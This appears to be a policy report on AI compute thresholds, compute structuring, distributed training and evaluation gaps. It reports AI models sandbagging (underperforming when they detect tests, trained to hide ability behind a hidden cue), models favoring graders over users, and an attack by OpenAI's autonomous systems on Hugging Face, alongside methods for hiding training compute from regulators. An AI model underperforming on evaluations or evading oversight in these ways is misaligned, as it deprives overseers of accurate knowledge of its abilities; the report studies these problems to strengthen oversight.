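
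Compute is harder to count for models built from other models. When a developer merges several models by averaging their weights, Erben and colleagues would count the compute for any shared starting model once, then add the compute used to train each model separately. For a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each token through only some of its parts, they would count only the largest of the existing models that the developer combined. A mixture built from ten models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, would then count as 9 × 10^24, but as 9 × 10^25 under the Commission's approach. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could hide compute in this way, but they knew of nobody doing so.

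The table applies both schemes to the example. "Over" means that the extra 2 × 10^24 operations take the model past 10^25.

| What the extra operations pay for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More training by the same developer | Over | Over, subject to a 20% allowance |
| Generating reusable data and keeping it private | Over | Under |
| Generating reusable data and publishing it | Under | Under |
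| Training a teacher or a separate reward model | Under | Under |
| Failed experiments | Under | Under |
| Training a second model, then averaging its weights with the first | Over | Over |
| More training by an independent company | Under | Over |

The 20% allowance is meant to spare developers from tracking minor operations. They could leave techniques out of their detailed accounts if those techniques together used less than 20% of the total compute, unless the authority asked for them. In the example, the later training is 18% of 1.1 × 10^25, so a developer might omit the work that takes the total over the threshold. The allowance does little harm when a model is far from the threshold, but it can determine whether a model close to it is counted as over.

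Erben and colleagues propose a stricter measurement rule that requires two estimates of training compute. The first is 6 × N × D, where N counts only the parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The second multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of peak speed they achieved. In 23 cases where both estimates were available, they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

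With a gap of that size, the formula in the example might give 9 × 10^24 for the main run and the chip records 1.26 × 10^25. A developer following the Commission's guidelines could then choose the formula and stay below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which is about 1.06 × 10^25. (An annex to their report specifies the harmonic mean, which gives 1.05 × 10^25.) A wide gap between the estimates would also give the regulator a reason to investigate.

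The two schemes have similar timing. Erben and colleagues would have developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to the main run, days to two weeks before it starts. By then a developer has settled the design and reserved the chips but has not yet used most of the compute. The Commission also expects an estimate before the run, and notice within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A developer with a lower estimate must keep monitoring the model's total compute throughout its life.

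That gives a developer some control over when notice is due. If it plans a main run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it owes no notice until it can reasonably foresee the later training, so it might delay formally deciding to do that training. But its budgets and chip reservations could show that it had intended to do the later training all along.

### When another company does the later training

A company that had no part in making the original model may do the extra training, since developers often release a model's weights for anyone to download. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this company becomes a provider, with duties of its own, only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission set this threshold high so that most fine-tuning would bring no new obligations.

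One third of 9 × 10^24 is 3 × 10^24, so an independent company could add 2 × 10^24 operations and owe nothing as a provider, although the same work would have put the original developer over the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count the two companies' training compute together. Hiring a contractor would not help the original developer, because the European Commission attributes work done on a provider's behalf to the provider. If it is unclear who made a modification, it may be attributed to whoever controls the weights.

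If the original model already has systemic risk, a company whose modification passes the one-third mark takes on the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission reasons that a change this large would alter the risks in ways the original provider could not foresee. It concedes that few modifications are this large today.

However, much smaller changes can greatly improve a model. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning with about a fifth of the compute used to train the underlying model. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, this raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. A company that did the same to someone else's model would stay well below the one-third mark.

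### Reasoning training

DeepSeek's result is an example of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. In a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that such training has weakened compute as a guide to ability. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the main run, known as pre-training, accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and more of it reliably brought more ability. (Google DeepMind has a stake in the question, since its parent company sells models that the Act covers.)

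Their main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would barely have changed the scores. If so, the 15% floor that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for fine-tuning would have excluded the reasoning training that produced the improvement.

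This comparison is rough because OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train o1, or confirm that it built the model on GPT-4o. The model also used more compute to answer each question, so training explains only part of the gain. Still, an operation of reasoning training seems to have added far more ability than an operation of pre-training, and a rule that adds the two together counts them equally.

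Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was also growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would have caught up in about five months. That growth has to slow once reasoning training uses a large share of a laboratory's chips, so the figures do not show the current split between the two. No developer appears to have published this split for a leading 2026 model.

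The definition of cumulative compute would matter more if reasoning training made up a larger share of compute. The AI Act counts the compute used to update the model during this training, so heavy use of it will push many models over 10^25. The developers best placed to stay below that line are those that use little reasoning training on a strong base model, or that focus on parts of development that aren't counted. For example, the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train reward models, though OpenAI researchers credited them, along with a system for checking answers, for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

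### Is compute still a usable filter?

Some critics conclude that regulators should stop relying on compute. Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and ability was becoming less predictable, since small models often outperform larger ones, and that a compute threshold ignores data quality and better training methods. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that year, he asked whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks instead.

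Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the same period, defended compute as an initial filter, the role Heim and Koessler also give it. Regulators need some way to choose which models to test, because testing every new one would hurt small companies most. Other filters, such as the number of users, are weaker indicators of a model's ability, and regulators can often apply them only after release.

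Using compute as a filter to decide which models get tested is a good answer to the complaint that compute measures risk badly. The filter can send many harmless models to testing without doing much damage. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody is then obliged to test it. The defence therefore also depends on Heim and Koessler's argument that a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule will usually end up with a less capable model.

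Distillation shows where that argument fails. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If the same ratio held for the largest models, which nobody has shown, a teacher trained with 10^26 operations could produce a student of nearly equal ability for 3 × 10^24, which is well below the EU threshold. Most of the compute behind the student's ability went into the teacher, and the student's count leaves that part out. A developer may therefore be able to cut counted compute without losing much ability, even if cutting total compute would reduce it.

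Developers also distil models for ordinary commercial reasons. Meta, for example, used a larger model called Behemoth to help train its smaller Llama 4 models. A low compute count is therefore not necessarily a sign of gaming.

The filter can still give regulators early warning. If dangerous abilities appear first in the models with the most compute, regulators will see them in the teacher before they spread to its students, and can then look for the same abilities in smaller models. This works only if the rule covers the teacher, and regulators may not get even that warning if a developer keeps its largest model for internal use.

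Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold will miss small models, but still recommend raising it to 10^26 so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In the EU, the Commission could still use other grounds to designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. Ansari similarly considers training compute a useful first screen that needs to be supplemented by other controls.

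A missed trigger does less damage in Europe because the Commission can still designate the model if officials notice it. The California, New York and Illinois laws have no equivalent. A distilled model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations is outside their definition of a frontier model, and a poor result on a safety test would not change that.

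## Can a training run split into smaller pieces be detected?

A developer that cannot lower a model's total compute could try to hide it by splitting or disguising the work so that no recorded piece meets the threshold. This is compute structuring, named after an offence in American banking law.

### The banking offence

A US bank must report any cash transaction over $10,000, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*. A customer with $27,000 in cash might try to avoid the report by making three deposits of $9,000 on different days. Federal appeals courts in several parts of the country did not treat this as a crime, but Congress made it one in 1986 because drug dealers were laundering money that way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*.

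The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to structure a transaction, or help or attempt to do so, for the purpose of evading the report, even if the money is legal. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or moving more than $100,000 a year in a pattern of illegal activity. The regulatory definition, quoted by the banking regulators' joint council FFIEC, covers cash "in any amount", at one or more institutions, on one or more days.

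Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant split up transactions to evade reporting requirements. In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that they also had to prove the defendant knew structuring was unlawful, and many pending cases failed. Congress removed the added requirement within the year.

Banks have a narrower duty. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. It does not have to add up deposits made over several weeks or at other banks. The offence covers that gap, because investigators who discover a split can prosecute the splitting itself.

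The AI laws need such an offence less, because the EU and state thresholds apply to a model's total training compute. A developer that trains one model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations in five pieces is still a frontier developer in California, and if it stays silent, it is breaking the law. Splitting helps only against rules that apply to a single computing job, customer or site, and against outsiders who use records of individual jobs, customers or sites to check the developer's own count.

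### Adding the pieces back together

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three forms of compute structuring. A developer can run the pieces in sequence, each job continuing from the partly trained model the last one produced, perhaps under another account or with another cloud provider. It can run them in parallel, training copies of the model in different places and periodically exchanging updates between them. Or it can disguise the training as something else, such as a weather simulation. They consider the sequential form the easiest and cheapest, since the technical work hardly changes.

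The proposed detection method has two steps. The cloud provider first sorts each job by three measurements that don't require seeing the customer's code: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. It classifies a job as training if all three measurements exceed their set levels, and as potentially training if only one or two do. The level for total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because each piece of a split run uses fewer operations than the whole run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the suggested level is 10^24.

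The second step adds up each customer's suspect jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, and parallel jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. The customer goes on a list for inspection if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of 1,070 Nvidia H100 chips.

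Suppose a customer runs five jobs of 3 × 10^25 operations, one after another. Each job is below the 10^26 threshold, but the method adds them up, gets a total of 1.5 × 10^26, and flags the customer.

Seferis and Fist argue that masking does not defeat this method, because a developer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the operations that training needs. The method also causes false alarms. About 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform 10^24 operations in a month, and a company may rent that many just to serve a finished model to its users. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections, reasoning that few companies can afford frontier training. However, more companies can afford to rent 1,000 chips for a month.

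Their paper argues that detection is feasible, but it reports no experiment and uses no provider's records. It also acknowledges that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not resemble frontier training. The rates of false alarms and misses are therefore unknown.

### Do the five assumptions hold?

The argument depends on five assumptions. The first is that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run. This looks roughly right, since most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). But some developers, such as Google and Meta, own their data centres and would be reporting on themselves.

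The second assumption, that providers keep records of usage, is the safest. Providers need to know how many chips a customer has reserved and for how long, and they monitor network traffic to keep their equipment running. Only some record how heavily each chip is used.

The third is customer identification. Providers know who pays them, but the payer may be a front for someone else. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and determine whether they were training AI models, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) describes. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the proposal as not enacted.

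The November 2026 export rule on renting chips to Chinese companies partly addresses this problem. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers need a license for any data centre that serves these companies, wherever it is, if the computing power exceeds 12 million units. That is about 760 H100s, which at their rated speed would reach 10^25 operations in five months. Suppliers will have to find out where their large customers are based, but because the rule covers only Chinese customers, regulators won't learn from it who else is training models or what they are training.

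The fourth assumption is that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist call this "only partially implemented", and the obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The method needs much more than occasional voluntary reports.

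Among developers that rent their chips, a failure here would do the most damage. If the five jobs in the example ran at five providers, each provider would see one job of 3 × 10^25 operations and have no reason to act. Good customer identification would not help, because nobody would be putting the records together. (The reverse is also true: shared records are of little use if every job is under a different false name.)

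Someone also has to read the reports. American banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers described by Orrick (2026). The letter also cites a 2024 finding by Congress's auditors that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. Lawmakers of both parties want to raise the dollar amount that triggers a report (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). A regulator of AI training would have far fewer reports to read.

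The last assumption is that the developer is in a hurry. Seferis and Fist allow 18 months for a training run and consider a delay of three years or more as good as prevention, because the rest of the field will have moved on. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, applies a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Faster growth makes a long run less attractive, because a rival can start later with better chips and still finish first. Hardware efficiency currently grows 1.37-fold a year, software efficiency threefold and spending 3.5-fold. The natural logarithms of these figures give continuous rates of 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, so T is about 4.5 months. Under a strict international agreement that slowed growth to 6%, 50% and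 3% a year, T would be about two years.

Tight regulation would therefore make evaders more patient, which weakens the assumption when detection matters most. Two years is still within the three years the method is designed to cover.

### Training on scattered hardware

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail in one case, where the parallel pieces of a run exchange almost no data. They thought this was unlikely because the experiments they knew of had trained models of at most a billion parameters on four servers. The largest published run of this kind is now Covenant-72B, which Rahman puts at 72.7 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Its compute is about a twentieth of the EU threshold, but it has more than 70 times as many parameters as the models in those earlier experiments.

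Rahman simulated how much further a well-funded evader could go. (Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors international limits on AI development.) In the simulation, the evader owns its hardware and divides it among many sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s, the level above which a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement would require registration. The sites communicate over ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, which are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. The run can last up to two years while a government searches for it.

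| Training compute reached | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary training compute for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first column accounts for the work lost when the copies drift apart between updates. The last column also accounts for memory limits. A small site cannot hold a very large model, so the evader has to train a smaller one on more data than is efficient.

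Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, using sites below every proposed monitoring limit. Based on the last column, I doubt this matters much for the laws now in force. For $31 million, the evader gets a model that could be matched by an ordinary run of 6.4 × 10^24 operations, which would be under the EU threshold. The $3.8 billion model is no better than one from an ordinary run at about a fifth of the state threshold. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on training above 10^24 operations is far more vulnerable, because an evader could break it for $1.6 million with almost no loss of quality.

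The adjustment for quality is uncertain. Rahman thinks it penalizes models too heavily when they are trained on moderately more data than is efficient, which developers often prefer, and the scaling law behind it could be wrong in either direction at this size. The estimates of losses from splitting come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the simulation extends them to up to 250 times that number. The simulation also assumes that the evader has enough fresh data. The result at 10^24 goes only slightly beyond what developers have done, while the result at 10^26 is mostly extrapolation.

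### What could find the scattered sites?

The two papers seem to disagree about network traffic because they consider different observers. Seferis and Fist expect even a thousandfold reduction in communication to leave a pattern visible to a cloud provider, which knows its customer and can ask why a training job is sending data outside the cluster at all. Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as very ineffective. An internet provider sees an encrypted connection carrying less than 40 megabits per second, which is within the capacity of an ordinary American household's line.

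Rahman therefore recommends looking for the chips and the people, using a register of chips with a way to verify their location, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and ordinary financial and intelligence work. Location checks would take years to become useful, since current chips lack the mechanism and owners generally can't add it later. Whistleblowing could start at once, and it works better when there are more sites, because each site needs people to set it up and maintain it. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward reports of chip export violations, and Rahman wants a similar scheme for unauthorized training.

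Another recommendation is to register clusters by memory as well as speed. Existing proposals count only speed, so they miss clusters with unusually large memory, which suit distributed training best. Evasion would still be possible with a memory limit, but Rahman estimates that a 10^25 run would be about 50% more expensive and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

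Dean Ball, a policy writer, went further in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (autumn 2024). He argued that if cloud companies must identify only customers above a certain amount of compute, everyone else can learn from the rule how to avoid it. He expected decentralized training to improve because almost everyone wants it to, including large companies that cannot get enough electricity in one place, universities with a few hundred chips each, and Chinese laboratories under export controls. He admitted that nobody knew how many sites a run could span or whether it could mix types of chip. Rahman cites later work in which mixed chips trained a model without loss of quality.

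Ball's argument is strong against thresholds for a single customer or facility, but weaker against a threshold for a whole model, because a split run still exceeds it. Rahman has more evidence than Ball had that splitting works, but still wants to keep the thresholds and add controls on hardware. The remaining disagreement is over how much enforcement is worth having. Ball feared that government would drive AI development out of sight, much as in the war on drugs, and a system of chip registers, informants and surprise inspections is the sort of enforcement he had in mind.

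### Companies and concealed actors

Ball was not much worried about OpenAI or the other leading companies. They have to sell their models openly, their invoices and chip orders leave a record, and their staff know what they trained. A regulator that discovers a hidden run a year late can still fine the company and impose the duties it avoided. The company would also gain little by hiding a run. Rahman estimates that distributed training at 10^25 operations costs about three times as much as ordinary training, so hiding the run accounts for roughly $20 million of the $31 million cost. That is well above what estimates suggest it would cost to comply with the AI Act. For companies, a modest ability to detect hidden runs is probably enough, and shared cloud records would provide much of it.

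Late detection may be useless against an actor that never intends to sell its model or notify anyone because, as Barnett points out, other governments might never be able to verify that every copy of a dangerous model was gone, and a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or more to train. Shared cloud records would expose this actor only if it rented its chips. If it smuggled them, a chip register or financial investigator may have no purchase records to follow. Rahman rates whistleblower schemes as highly effective against private groups but not against states, whose staff are mostly out of reach of another country's rewards and protections.

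## How can an evaluation fail to show a capability that is there?

Safety frameworks, and the state laws that now hold large developers to them, tie safeguards to what a model can do. This avoids using training compute as a proxy, but someone has to measure the capability, usually the developer. A model may get the same low score because it lacks the capability, because the testers did too little to bring it out, because someone picked a test that suited the developer, or because the model performed below its best.

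### A score is a lower bound

A model that breaks into a practice computer system during a test can break into systems of that kind, but one that fails may still be able to do so with better tools or a second try. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability, unless the model guessed luckily or memorized answers in training. The gap between the score and the model's true ability depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do.

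A model can do much more with tools, so a developer that tests the model alone but sells it as part of an agent underestimates its product. Companies often sell models this way. In an agent, other software, called a harness, lets the model run programs, search and check its work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and that testing a complete agent is still expensive.

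An evaluation can also miss a capability because of which version of the model it tests, and when. Outside testers used to receive only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for some risks, because a company may use a model internally long before selling it. Its example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which arose much earlier in development. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that even an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change the model or the software around it.

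Even after testing is finished, the result can depend on how the scores are analyzed. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested, as one explanation for the lower figure, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If so, weak tests in the past would make later progress look faster than it was.

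### One attempt or three

Suppose a framework requires safeguards once a model can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model solves 35% of them in one attempt. If each attempt at a task has an independent 35% chance of success, the chance of failing three times in a row is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 27%. The model would then solve about 73% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and about 58% in two. The same model therefore sets off the trigger if the tester allows two or three attempts, but not if the tester allows only one.

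Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much harder for a given model than others. If the model has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, it still averages 35% in one attempt. In three attempts it solves 94% of the easier half and 27% of the harder half, or about 60% overall. If it always solves the same 35% of tasks and never any others, extra attempts add nothing. Feedback can increase the gain from extra attempts, since a model that sees why it failed may do better next time. The tester has to run the repeated attempts, because the result can't be calculated from the single-attempt score alone.

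The number of attempts an evaluation should count depends on the danger. Someone breaking into a computer can see when an attack has worked and can often try again easily, so a single-attempt score understates the threat. A novice trying to grow a pathogen may have no way to tell which of three sets of instructions is right, so the model's first answer is a better guide to the danger. If a framework sets a pass mark but not the number of attempts, the tester can decide whether the trigger fires by choosing that number.

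### Four explanations for a low score

Testing can be weak without any bad intent. For example, the staff may have had only two weeks and a poor harness. Selective testing, or "benchmark shopping", means running or reporting only the tests whose results are convenient. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which either the developer arranges or the model produces by itself.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
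|---|---|
| Weak testing | Another team gets higher scores from the same model with better tools or more attempts, on harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones |
| Selective testing | Logs contain runs that the published report leaves out, or staff chose the test after seeing results |
| Sandbagging arranged by the developer | Instructions, training data or staff messages aim at lower scores on particular tests |
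| Sandbagging by the model | Scores fall when the model can tell it is in a test, its reasoning refers to the test, and nothing in its instructions or training data asks for a low score |

Some cases fit none of these neatly. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer may try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge but only suppress it. The model then scores low and the developer honestly believes the knowledge is gone, but a little more training brings it back.

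Selective testing can hide a capability through chance alone. If the pass mark is 50%, a model that would solve 52% of all possible tasks of some kind should pass, but on a random set of 100 tasks it will score below 50 about 31% of the time. A developer that tests it on three such sets has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one failing score. Reporting only that score would be deceptive, even though all three tests are sound.

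Companies already pick among test results when a high score helps them. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta tried 27 private versions of its models on a public chatbot ranking before releasing Llama 4. With a safety trigger, a low score helps the company instead. A developer can also choose a lenient tester. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. They propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from choosing favorable auditors.

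If a framework named a specific public benchmark, the company could no longer choose the test. None of the leading companies' frameworks appears to tie a capability threshold to a public benchmark score alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described their thresholds in words and chosen the tests themselves. The closest case is xAI's August 2025 framework, which set a loose limit on behavior rather than a capability threshold. It made release conditional on a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure.

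One weakness of public benchmarks is that developers can train for them, whether or not they mean to. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report for alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. For a test of dangerous ability, gaming would mean learning to fail the published questions while keeping the skill.

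### Volkswagen's defeat device

The best-documented case of a product detecting that it was being tested comes from the car industry. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hoped to show that diesel cars could meet strict American pollution limits, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure their emissions. In 2013 the engineers drove three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed within the limit on most routes.

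Both Volkswagens had passed the official procedure on rollers in a California state laboratory, and they would have passed however many times the laboratory repeated it. The road tests exposed the problem because they measured the same gas under different conditions. The BMW also made it hard to argue that road driving was simply harsher than the laboratory cycle.

The measurements did not establish a cause, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulators tested the updated cars, found that emissions on the road were still too high, and varied their laboratory tests to find out why. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation, the company admitted that its software recognized tests and switched the pollution controls fully on for them. The software used signals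 such as the position of the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers.

Investigators thus needed an unofficial test to find the discrepancy, and the power to withhold approval to get an explanation. Finding a discrepancy is harder for an AI evaluator. Investigators could measure nitrogen oxides with the same instrument on a road and in a laboratory to check whether the car behaved differently. Nobody can directly measure how much a model would help a real attacker, so the evaluator can only compare one test with another.

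### Can testers detect sandbagging?

Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that instructions alone could make the leading models of the time score lower on questions about dangerous subjects while their general scores held up. Recent models can often tell they are being tested, and some then behave differently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports, from Apollo's work with OpenAI, that models can increasingly favor what a grader wants over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues. None of this proves that a given low score is false, and there appears to be no public case of a developer arranging a false low score on a safety evaluation.

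To find out whether testers would notice, Taylor and colleagues ran a blind exercise led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A "red team" prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless a hidden cue appeared in the input. The cue let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. One of the two underperformed on most tests, the other only on hacking tasks. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, so that strange behavior alone would not prove that a model was underperforming.

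A "blue team" of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, the one that hid its hacking ability. They wrongly judged all three benign models to be sandbagging, each with more than 90% confidence, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed" was the one that underperformed almost everywhere.

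In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They now caught the broad sandbagger and cleared one of the benign models, but they lost confidence in their earlier correct answer about the other sandbagger. They were right about two of the five models, while tossing a coin would average two and a half. In each phase they caught one of the two sandbaggers, and they wrongly accused all three benign models in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues warn against treating these figures as detection rates, because the whole exercise, including a practice round, involved ten models and a single blue team.

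One technique, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the same test, did restore its full performance. Examples from other tests did not have this effect. The blue team ran out of time to try the technique on the hacking tasks, but later analysis suggests it would have exposed the second sandbagger there. It is an imperfect way to catch sandbaggers because it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too.

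That flaw matters less than it seems for a trigger rule, because a capability threshold concerns what the model can do. If one worked example raises a model's score above the threshold, the safeguards should apply, whether the earlier score was low because of sandbagging, a training accident or an unfamiliar question format. A single example is unlikely to teach a model much chemistry or hacking. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers do this kind of training as a precaution, without waiting for proof of sandbagging.

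The result may not carry over to the cases people worry about most. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and the red team had trained them directly to underperform. Underperformance that arises from a model's own goals could be harder to remove, though it could also be easier to notice if the model reasons about its strategy in writing. The technique also needs questions with clear right answers, which many tests of dangerous ability lack, and an outside tester needs the developer's permission to train the model.

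### What outside evaluators can now see

Telling the four explanations apart requires test logs, training records and conversations with staff, which developers keep private. Access to them widened during 2026. From mid-February to mid-March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

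Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun to give METR such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with tools similar to those its own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. According to EconoTimes, it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

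METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on November 5. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and taken no payment. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement describes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say where they rested on missing evidence, so readers know how much is missing but cannot check it.

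The access still made a difference to one trigger in Anthropic's framework, an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. After seeing a private version of the company's August risk report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

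OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and how they work internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details its terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the other assessors' terms. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

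| Arrangement | Scope | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment, with broad access to internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions and interprets the categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert oversight | OpenAI must confirm what employees say before publication, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
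| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research and Transluce to redact confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Both groups may explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers should be able to tell if the scope was narrow, even if they can't tell why.

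Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

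These limits make some of the four explanations harder to check than others. An evaluator who can see the full logs has a good chance of spotting weak or selective testing, because missing runs and untried tools leave traces. Evidence that a developer arranged sandbagging is more likely to be in staff messages or in the memory of an employee who isn't on the approved list. OpenAI's first assessments also concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so an outsider could complete one without checking whether a capability test understated what the model can do. The terms Transluce published cover running the models and reading their reasoning but don't mention training them, the only technique that reliably restored hidden performance in the UK exercise.

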